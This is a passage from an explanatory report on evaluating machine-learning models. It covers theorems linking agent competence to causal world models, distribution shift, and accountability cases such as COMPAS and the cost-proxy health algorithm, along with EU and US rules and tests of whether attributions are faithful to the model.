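Their agent makes one decision and receives a payoff. Someone intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what has changed, but the agent cannot retrain. Its regret is the gap between its expected payoff and the best possible expected payoff. The interventions include setting any variable to a fixed value, transforming it in some other way that ignores the other variables, and choosing among such changes at random. If the agent has zero regret under all of them, an observer can use its decisions alone to work out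 the causal links and probabilities among all the variables that affect the payoff.

For example, in the earlier umbrella decision, a perfect agent carries its umbrella when the chance of rain is above 20%. Suppose a machine will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent starts carrying its umbrella when q passes 1/9, the natural chance of rain must be 10%, because 1/9 + 8/9 × 10% = 20%. Now suppose someone seeds the clouds, and another machine will prevent rain with probability r. If the agent stops carrying its umbrella when r passes 50%, the chance of rain with seeding must be 40%, because 50% × 40% = 20%. An observer can therefore learn from the agent's choices alone, without looking at the weather, that seeding raises the chance of rain from 10% to 40%.

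We can infer slightly less from an imperfect agent's choices. If its regret is never more than a twentieth of the nuisance of carrying the umbrella, it could switch between leaving the umbrella and taking it anywhere between a 19% and a 21% chance of rain. Richens and Everitt show that for small regrets, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the regret, and the model may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for low regret. Within their framework, testing performance under enough interventions therefore tests causal knowledge.

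The framework requires that the observer know how the payoff depends on the variables and that some change in the environment alter the best decision. It also excludes a few finely balanced environments. Most importantly, the agent's decision must not affect the outcome through the environment, an effect called mediation. This rules out the pneumonia case, because admitting patients to hospital changes their chance of survival. Richens and Everitt expected that the proof could be extended, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title states the same conclusion "even under mediation".

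The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Like the analyst with the hospital records, an agent trained only on records from one setting needs either interventions or outside assumptions to learn what causes what.

### Agents that can reach many goals

A later theorem keeps the environment the same and varies the goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can see the full state of an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it receives goals made up of a sequence of steps. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. The agent's failure rate, δ, is the largest proportion by which its chance of success may fall below the best possible chance.

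The paper shows how to extract a predictive model from the agent's choices. For example, an observer could offer a robot two ways to succeed at a task involving a sticky door. The robot can press a left button and then try the door 100 times, succeeding if it opens at most k times, or press a right button first and succeed if the door opens more than k times. Its first press reveals which result it treats as more likely. If the robot switches from right to left when the observer raises k to about 70, the observer can infer that the door opens on about 70% of tries.

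Let p be the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another, and p̂ the observer's estimate. Then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives the largest possible error when p is 0.5.

| Depth of goals, n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long goals must encode a fairly accurate model. But the model's error can still be large relative to the probability of a rare event. If p is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore be highly competent by this standard and still badly misjudge the chance of a rare accident.

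The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only need to reach their goal with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that no useful limits on the probabilities can be derived from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect. They also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in line with 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

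An agent can have this kind of predictive model and still not know what causes what. Suppose a robot nurse can only issue prescriptions, and each prescription changes both the dose a patient takes and the dose on the chart. The robot could produce any effect it aimed for without knowing whether the dose or the chart was responsible, and it would go wrong only if someone changed one without the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Testing an agent on many varied tasks in one environment therefore can't replace tests in which the environment changes.

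*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see everything. The original proof requires the agent to be competent at only n goals for each probability, but each goal combines a huge number of alternatives. For example, "the door opens at most 50 times in 100" covers more than 10²⁹ different sequences. Cifuentes uses much simpler goals, but their number grows exponentially with depth.

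### Can ordinary accuracy predict accuracy after a shift?

Testers would need far fewer conditions if a good score on ordinary data reliably indicated a good score elsewhere. In 2021 John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues reported evidence of this, a pattern they called "accuracy on the line". They tested many image classifiers on ordinary images and on images from a different source, such as wildlife cameras in new places. Classifiers that did better on the ordinary images usually did better on the new ones too, and when the two scores were plotted against each other on a suitable scale, the points lay close to a straight line. Accuracy was often lower on the new images, but a developer could still choose the best model with an ordinary test.

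The same researchers found weaker correlations for some kinds of artificial damage to images and for tissue slides from new hospitals. We can also learn little from the pattern about models that start with nearly equal scores, like the copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. In 2022 Damien Teney and colleagues reported real datasets in which the relationship was reversed, so choosing the most accurate model on ordinary data meant choosing a worse one for the new data. This can happen when a shortcut works better than the real signal in the ordinary data but fails in the new data.

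Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many popular benchmarks show a straight-line relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data because their shifts leave the useful shortcuts intact. If so, a high score on these benchmarks is good evidence of how a model will perform on similar new data, but not of how it will perform when a shortcut stops working. A tester has to know which shortcuts are plausible before choosing a shift that would expose them.

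### Does better prediction lead to better action?

Developers have started giving language-model agents extra training in predicting the results of actions, hoping this will make them act better. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether correct predictions caused the improvement. They trained copies of a small language model, with about 7 billion parameters, for household tasks in a text simulation, such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. One copy was rewarded for predicting what would really happen next. Another was rewarded for matching a real observation from another moment, which was usually the wrong answer. A third was rewarded at random, by a virtual coin flip.

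| Training | Correct predictions | Success on a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The copy trained on mismatched observations predicted much worse than the untrained model but kept about nine-tenths of the improvement on single attempts. These agents chose from a list of permitted actions. Without the list, the copy trained on true observations succeeded on only 9.0% of attempts, compared with 14.5% for the copy trained on mismatched observations and 14.3% for the one trained on coin flips. Che and colleagues found that all the trained copies considered alternative actions more often and got stuck in loops less, which probably explains much of the gain.

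The result is consistent with the theorems about agents, which concern the model implied by an agent's choices rather than the predictions it writes down. In one episode, the copy trained on mismatched observations wrote that the microwave would not heat the apple, then used the microwave and completed the task. The result shows that a developer needs a comparison like this one before crediting an agent's success to better prediction. Larger agents may behave differently, since Che and colleagues tested only small models in simulated environments.

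Few robotics benchmarks allow such a comparison. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) surveys 160 of them. Of these, 113 measure how successfully a robot or other agent acts, and 43 score predictions that no agent acts on. Only four turn predictions into actions and score the result, and only 11 directly compare systems that predict with systems that go straight from observation to action. Jena and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks cannot establish whether predicting the world makes robots better at acting in it.

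### Tests that nobody can run

More varied accuracy tests can be enough when experiments are easy to run and harmless. An online shop can show two versions of a page to thousands of randomly chosen visitors, and the developers of a chess program can have it play millions of games against opponents designed to exploit its weaknesses. Here, a separate test of structure may do little to improve predictions of performance, though it could still help developers find out why a model failed.

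In other cases there may be too many conditions to test. If a tester can leave each of 20 yes-or-no variables alone, force it to yes or force it to no, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. Most of them may not matter, but the tester needs to know something about the causes to decide which ones to skip.

Other tests would be dangerous, such as withholding intensive care from asthma patients with pneumonia. At the death rates in the earlier illustration, withholding it from 100 of these patients would cause about 20 additional deaths. A central bank cannot rerun a decade to compare two policies, and a model that forecasts results ten years ahead takes ten years to test.

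A simulator avoids the danger and the delay, but simulated patients respond only to the causes that its programmers included. If the programmers believed that asthma protects people from pneumonia, the faulty model's predictions would match the simulated results. Real data from a range of hospitals would be better, but if all of them send asthma patients to intensive care, the data still won't show what happens to those patients without it.

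Someone has to decide whether to use the model before those results exist. If the missing test matters, they need other evidence, such as an inspection like the one that exposed the asthma pattern.

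## Does accountability require transparency when a model is accurate?

So far, this report has discussed inspecting a model to find out how well it will predict. The people affected by its outputs may have other reasons to inspect it. Suppose a bank's model judges 95% of loan applicants correctly. If 100,000 people apply, it misjudges 5,000 of them, and no applicant can tell from the accuracy figure whether she is one of them. Even if the model judged her correctly, an applicant who was turned down may want to know why.

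A bank, hospital or court is accountable for a decision if it has to answer for the decision and the people affected can challenge it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether that is possible when nobody can see how the model behind the decision works. The question is hard partly because people want transparency for several purposes, which call for different information.

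### What people need to see

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision about credit, insurance or housing if they don't know why the company made it. Someone who suspects a clerical error, for example, needs to see the data the company used and how much each item mattered.

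*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports a worry that opaque systems make it harder to decide who is morally or legally responsible when a patient is harmed. Some of that difficulty would remain even if the model were readable, because a court would still have to find out who chose it, how they tested it, and what the doctor knew.

| Purpose | What the person needs to see |
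|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | The facts that decided this case and the rule that made them count |
| Finding an input error | The data used in this case and the effect of each item on the output |
| Assigning responsibility | Records of who built, tested, approved and used the model |
| Checking the target | The outcome the model predicts, and data on the outcome people care about |

### Goals that nobody can fully write down

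In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued that a model needs an explanation when the problem is incompletely specified, meaning that developers cannot turn everything they care about into a quantity to optimise and test. They distinguished these missing requirements from uncertainty, which can be quantified, as when a radar operator estimates the error in a missile's position.

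Some of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples concern safety, since engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Others concern fairness, which may be too abstract to encode in full, and proxies, where a developer optimises something easier to measure than the real goal. An explanation lets a person compare the model's behaviour with requirements the score leaves out. They did not think every system needs an explanation. Systems that prevent aircraft collisions, for example, do not need one because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the systems in practice.

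This directly answers the view that accuracy is enough, because a score measures success only at the task somebody wrote down. But almost every real goal is specified incompletely to some degree, and the account doesn't say how incomplete a goal must be before an explanation is needed. The account also depends on what the reader of the explanation already knows, as the asthma pattern showed. And if people can identify what the score omits, they can often add it to the tests, which reduces the need for an explanation.

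### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues described the best-known case of a faulty proxy in 2019. American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra attention to people with complex health needs. The algorithm the researchers studied predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and race was not among its inputs. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. The researchers examined data on 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white.

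The algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and white patients, and those with the same score went on to cost about the same regardless of race. But at the same score, Black patients were sicker. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care, and the algorithm had correctly learned this difference in spending.

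Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the gap in health at the threshold would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same kinds of inputs with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer then confirmed the problem in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

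The researchers found the fault without reading the algorithm's formula. They had each patient's score, knew that the target was cost, and could link the scores to medical records that showed how ill each patient was. Had they only read the formula, they might well have missed the fault, since past diagnoses and bills would seem sensible inputs to a formula for medical need. Testing accuracy on cost separately for each race would not have revealed it either. Comparing the scores with a different outcome, illness, exposed the fault, and an outsider can do that only with access to the scores and the right records. For checking a target, such access can be more useful than a readable model.

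In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues generalised the criticism to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction, such as scores for criminal defendants or for families reported to child-welfare agencies. Developers usually justify these systems by their accuracy, but Wang and colleagues identified seven recurring flaws that undermine this justification. For example, the target may not match the real goal, and developers may confuse a forecast with knowledge of what an intervention would do. They concluded that developers should have to show a system is legitimate before anyone uses it.

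Another flaw is that these decisions are hard to contest. A defendant whom a program rates as likely to reoffend cannot prove at sentencing that he won't, whereas someone accused of a past act can produce an alibi. The defendant can only dispute the data or the reasoning, so if he can't see the reasoning, he has very little to argue with. Giving everyone a proper hearing would help, but it would use up much of the time and money the system was supposed to save.

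### A secret score in a criminal sentence

A court faced this problem in *State v. Loomis*. In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The scores put him at high risk, and the judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how the program had weighed the information about him.

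Loomis appealed, arguing that the secrecy denied him his right to a sentence based on accurate information. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It held that he could check his own answers to the questionnaire and the public records behind the score, and that the judge had other good grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required each report to carry a written warning stating, among other things, that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the program classifies minorities.

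Checking the inputs is less useful than the court assumed if nobody knows their weights. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, whom a New York parole board turned down in 2016 despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found that one of the answers behind his COMPAS score was wrong. Because the weights were secret, he could not show the board how much the mistake had raised his score. With a published points system, he could have recalculated the score himself.

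Neither case is a good test of whether accuracy can excuse secrecy, because COMPAS is not very accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that it was right about 65% of the time when predicting whether defendants in a Florida county would be arrested again within two years. Rodríguez would have had the same difficulty with a much more accurate score, though fewer people would have been in his position.

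### The right to an explanation

Loomis relied on the special protections of criminal law. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued that people have a right to explanations well beyond criminal law, including from employers and lenders. She based this right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to those with power over their lives and to act on those interests effectively.

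This ability involves both contesting past decisions and planning for future ones. A woman rejected for a job may want to object that the company broke its own rules, which she can do only if she knows the rules and how the company applied them to her. She may also want to apply again. If she learns that she lacked a qualification, she can get it, and if the reason was a gap in her employment ten years ago, she can stop applying to employers who use the same software. This knowledge matters to her even if the model correctly predicted that she would do badly in the job, so a high accuracy score does not satisfy her claim to it.

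Vredenburgh thought the right requires that people know the general rule behind a decision and the facts that led to it in their case, but not a complete technical account. Organisations sometimes object that they would have to reveal trade secrets, or that applicants would learn to game the system. These concerns have to be weighed against the interest of applicants, who often have little choice about dealing with the institution. Gaming is a serious worry when applicants can change an input without changing what it is meant to measure, as when they copy keywords into a CV, but much less so when the way to improve a score is to pay off a debt.

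The right may still restrict which models an organisation can use. If a network's output depends on small contributions from a thousand inputs, there may be no short, truthful explanation of why it rejected someone. An organisation that owes people reasons would then have to use a different model or base its decisions on something else.

### Are human judges any more transparent?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2018 that demands like these hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. A judge explains a sentence by giving her reasons and aims, and nobody expects her to describe the activity of her neurons. Even her stated reasons may not be the real ones. In a passage quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, Zerilli and colleagues observe that people are "frequently mistaken" about their own motives and can invent reasons afterwards. They concluded that explanations of an algorithm's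 decisions should be required only at the level expected of a person. London made a similar comparison with doctors' judgement.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that a double standard is sometimes justified, for instance in automated transport. We can usually understand a human driver's mistake by asking what she saw and what she was trying to do. An automated car may fail in ways that no person would, and describing it as if it had beliefs and goals may not help prevent the next crash. In that case, engineers need to know how its design led to the failure.

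Scale is another reason to treat programs and people differently. A fault in a widely sold program affects defendants everywhere it is used, and in the same direction, while one judge's prejudice affects only the defendants in her courtroom. A defendant can also question a human expert, and a judge's written reasons, even if incomplete, give an appeal court something to examine. But a program is easier to examine in one respect, because an investigator can run it again with a single answer changed, while a judge asked to sentence the same man again would remember him. Rodríguez's lawyers could have used such a test if the company had allowed it.

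Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with human minds is a strong argument against banning opaque systems altogether. But the comparison doesn't rule out an advantage for readable systems. If human reasoning is a poor standard of transparency, we may prefer a tool that is more transparent.

### Do people notice more mistakes when they can see the model?

One supposed advantage of readable models is that people can catch their errors. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments, published in 2021, that asked a total of 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model had two inputs for some participants and eight for others. Half saw the formula, with the weight on each input, and half saw only the prediction. The models' predictions were practically the same in every condition, so any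 difference between the groups had to come from the presentation.

People who saw the two-input formula were better at working out what the model would predict for a new apartment, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely. The model's price was far too high for an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who saw only the prediction. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. Consistent with this, the disadvantage disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

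The participants were not estate agents, and they spent only a few minutes with the model. The doctors who found the asthma pattern were experts who studied a model at length before anyone used it, which is a much better setting for finding faults. The experiments therefore cast more doubt on whether a visible formula will help a busy user with each decision than on the value of inspection by specialists.

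Hatherley and colleagues raise similar doubts about explanations added to opaque models in medicine. Such an explanation only approximates the model and often leaves out a great deal. Even a complete description of how a model reached its diagnosis does not show that the diagnosis is justified. If a heat map highlights part of a breast scan, a doctor who disagrees with the model learns where it responded but gets little reason to change her mind.

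*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a later article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that critics of these explanations have gone too far. It accepts that the explanations are approximations, but holds that they can still improve users' practical understanding of a system, make doctors and AI more accurate as a team, and help doctors justify their decisions. The first claim is plausible, since an approximation can leave out details and still be useful. The claim about accuracy needs evidence from trials, because an explanation may also make a wrong answer more convincing.

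Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran such a trial in 2023. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when a heat map was added as an explanation. Models with deliberate faults, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without a heat map and by 9.1 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The heat maps may therefore help a little with a good model, but they did not reliably keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty one.

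For a hospital, a model's effect on this combined accuracy matters more than the model's own score. Hatherley and colleagues use this point against London's argument for the most accurate model. A more accurate model benefits patients only if doctors use it sensibly, and some may ignore advice they cannot understand. A slightly less accurate model that doctors use well could therefore save more lives. London would probably agree that only a trial can settle this, since he also wanted evidence about patients' outcomes. The apartment experiments show that doctors' preference for readable models is not evidence that they use those models better.

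### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

London's charge of "lethal prejudice" depends on the assumption that predictions about patients become somewhat less accurate when a hospital insists on a readable model. Many researchers have taken this for granted. Hatherley and colleagues quote DARPA's 2016 announcement of a research programme on explainable AI, which described an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability. Rudin objected that the announcement's well-known chart of this trade-off was not based on real data. In her experience, simple and complicated methods often perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables of meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure.

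For example, simple models can predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which draws on a questionnaire with well over 100 items. Dressel and Farid's formula used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, and it was right 66.8% of the time on the Florida data, against 65.4% for COMPAS. A rule list by Rudin and her colleagues, short enough to memorise, did about as well. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check these rules in seconds and see what is objectionable about them, including their use of sex.

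The medical examples are mixed. A readable model did slightly better than a random forest on pneumonia, but logistic regression did much worse than a random forest on hepatitis. However, logistic regression is only one readable method, and the hepatitis data covered too few patients to support a firm conclusion.

Rudin and other researchers have also given a theoretical reason to expect good simple models. It concerns the Rashomon set of nearly optimal models. Suppose that every complicated model in the class has a simple model close to it, in the sense that the two give similar outputs. If the Rashomon set is wide enough, it must then contain a simple model. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the set. If one model in 1,000 is nearly optimal, and 5,000 simple models are scattered through the class as if at random, the chance that at least one of them is nearly optimal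 is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

If only one model in a million is nearly optimal, the chance is about 0.5%.

Noise helps explain why the set of nearly optimal models might be large for problems like predicting reoffending. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* argues that when outcomes are noisy, complicated models tend to overfit, so analysts who check their work on validation data move to simpler classes of model. Nearly optimal models make up a larger share of those classes. If several very different methods reach about the same accuracy on a dataset, a simple model with similar accuracy may well exist.

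The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that simple models are spread throughout the class. No short rule about the brightness of individual pixels can recognise a dog, so for photographs the simple models are all bad, even if many complicated ones are good. The same is true of raw sound and text. The argument also shows only that a good simple model exists. Finding it can take a lot of computation, and a loan applicant may still not understand a model that is mathematically simple.

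Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends on the problem, and a developer can investigate it by trying to build a readable model. Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. She also suggested a weaker rule, under which anyone selling an opaque model would have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This would give a hospital the figures it needs to apply London's argument, which does not count against a readable model that misses no more cases of a disease than the opaque one.

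### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act treats accuracy and transparency as separate duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their lifetime. The article sets no figure, but the provider must declare the measures it used and the results. Article 13, according to the Commission, requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output. The instructions must also describe the system's performance for particular groups, "when appropriate", and any technical features that help explain its outputs, "where applicable". A provider that meets its accuracy target must still meet these transparency requirements. Neither article requires a model that is interpretable by design.

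Unlike Article 13, which provides information to the organisation using the system (the deployer), Article 86 gives rights to the person affected by a decision. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers most of the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and access to essential services. If a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They do not have to show that the system was inaccurate. The deployer does not have to reveal the model's formula, but it will struggle to explain the main elements of a decision if it does not know what influenced the output.

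Articles 13 and 15 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to December 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page.

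People probably can't do much with Article 86 before the end of 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The July regulation also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, the exemption could leave many rejected applicants without the new right for years.

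People affected by automated decisions may already have an older right to an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Loomis had no such procedure. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, suggests that Article 86 may add little to this right in practice. Article 86 could still matter where a person makes the final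 decision with a system's help, since the GDPR right mainly concerns fully automated decisions.

American bank regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, separated the two questions differently. It divided model validation into three parts, which the consultancy Protiviti (2026) lists as conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened, while conceptual soundness concerns whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. A credit model could therefore pass either of these two parts and fail the other.

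On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other main federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps all three parts but is more flexible about conceptual soundness. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, it suggests that banks might instead use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. Comparison is a weak substitute if the models learned from the same records. Every pneumonia model that the researchers inspected had learned that asthma lowers the risk, so comparing them would only have made the pattern look more trustworthy.

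The guidance is also not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from one of the three regulators, announced plans to ask for comments on how banks use these systems. Until there is more specific guidance, a bank that uses a language model to help assess loan applications must decide for itself which controls are appropriate.

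## How can one test whether an explanation matches the model?

A rejected loan applicant, a doctor and a bank's own engineers may rely on an explanation of a model's output, but they usually cannot tell by reading it whether it accurately describes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible explanation may not be faithful to the model. They argue that researchers should not test faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

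Better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would tend to trust the model at the right times. But the highlighting would misrepresent how the model reached each answer.

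Researchers have to test an explanation against the model itself, by changing the model's inputs, weights or internal activations and checking whether the results are what the explanation implies. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail for some inputs, because explanations simplify the model. They think it is more useful to measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than to keep proving that no method is perfectly faithful.

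### Removing the most important inputs

Many explanations are attributions, which give each input a score for its importance to an output. A removal test checks the scores as follows:

1. Rank the inputs by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked inputs with a neutral value, such as the average colour of a photograph.
3. Measure how much the model's output or accuracy changes.
4. Compare the change with the effect of removing inputs in a random order.

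If the attribution is faithful, removing the top-ranked parts of the input should change the model's output more than removing random parts. An insertion test instead starts from a blank input and restores the top-ranked parts.

The drop in accuracy after pixels are removed can be a misleading measure of how much useful information they held. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels missing were right 63.5% of the time, so most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on images like these.

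They therefore proposed a variant called "remove and retrain", or ROAR. The researcher deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. By this standard, three common attribution methods did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

Retraining solves one problem, but it means the researcher is testing a different model. The predictor 2·x2 from the drug example uses only the chart entry x2, which always equals the dose x1, so a faithful explanation gives all the credit to the chart. If a researcher deletes the chart entries and retrains, the new model uses the dose instead and loses no accuracy, so the faithful explanation appears to be wrong. Replacing every chart entry with the average of 3, without retraining, raises the mean squared error from 0 to 8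 for doses of 1 to 5, which shows that the original model depends on the chart. Retraining is better for finding out which inputs carry information about the outcome than which ones a particular model uses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are gone, and recommend repeating the test with larger and larger deletions.

A good ROAR score may also have nothing to do with the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heat maps before running the test. Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, but it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because a blurred map removes solid patches of an image, while a sharp one removes scattered pixels that can often be predicted from their neighbours. On photographs of birds, deleting a random half of the pixels left the retrained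 network 71% accurate, but deleting a random rectangle of the same area left it 28% accurate. A fair random baseline should therefore remove patches of about the same size and shape as the attribution does.

### A test of sales attributions

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, applied removal tests to a network that predicts 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90 days. One network covers 174,685 combinations of shop and item. To explain a forecast, Kechyn starts with a neutral input and reveals groups of real inputs in a fixed order, such as the seasonal pattern, the recent trend and promotions. Each group gets credit for the change it produces:

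contribution of group k = forecast with groups 1 to k − forecast with groups 1 to k − 1

The contributions and the neutral forecast always add up exactly to the real forecast. This does not show that the contributions are right, because it holds for any order. Suppose the model forecasts 10 sales from a neutral input, 20 with either the trend or the promotion alone, and 40 with both. Revealing the trend first gives the trend a contribution of 10 and the promotion 20. Revealing the promotion first swaps these values. Kechyn acknowledges that the contributions depend on the order and on the choice of neutral input.

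In a random sample of 30 series, removing inputs in order of importance changed the forecast faster than removing them in random order. The average gap was 0.22 for deletion and 0.27 for insertion, and both were statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p < 0.01). But the standard deviations across series were 0.24 and 0.44. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the ranking did worse than random order for nearly a fifth of series on deletion and about a quarter on insertion. A shop manager therefore has some reason to trust the method in general, but less to trust its explanation of any one forecast.

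The test also seems to have used a different attribution from the one the manager would see. Kechyn repeated the test with several random background samples for SHAP, a way of estimating Shapley values. This suggests that SHAP produced the ranking. If so, the results support the ranking of individual days and inputs but provide little evidence about the credits for whole groups.

Kechyn also used the SHAP scores to study promotions in 40 series where promotions were neither very rare nor nearly constant. In the median series, inputs on promotion days were about as important as those on other days (a ratio of 1.02), and the ratio was above 2 in only about 20% of series. Kechyn stresses that even a high score would show only that the model relies on promotions, not that promotions cause sales.

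### Scrambling the weights or the labels

If an explanation depends on what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. After each step, they compared the new explanation, a heat map, with the original.

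Researchers have trained networks on data with shuffled labels. The networks got more than 95% of the training examples right by memorising them, but could only guess on new ones. If a heat map of a CT scan looks the same when researchers train the network on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Simple gradient maps, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed substantially in both tests, as did Grad-CAM maps. But maps from guided backpropagation, which ignores negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained model or training data. Such a map can look convincing whatever the network has learned, because it outlines the object in the photograph.

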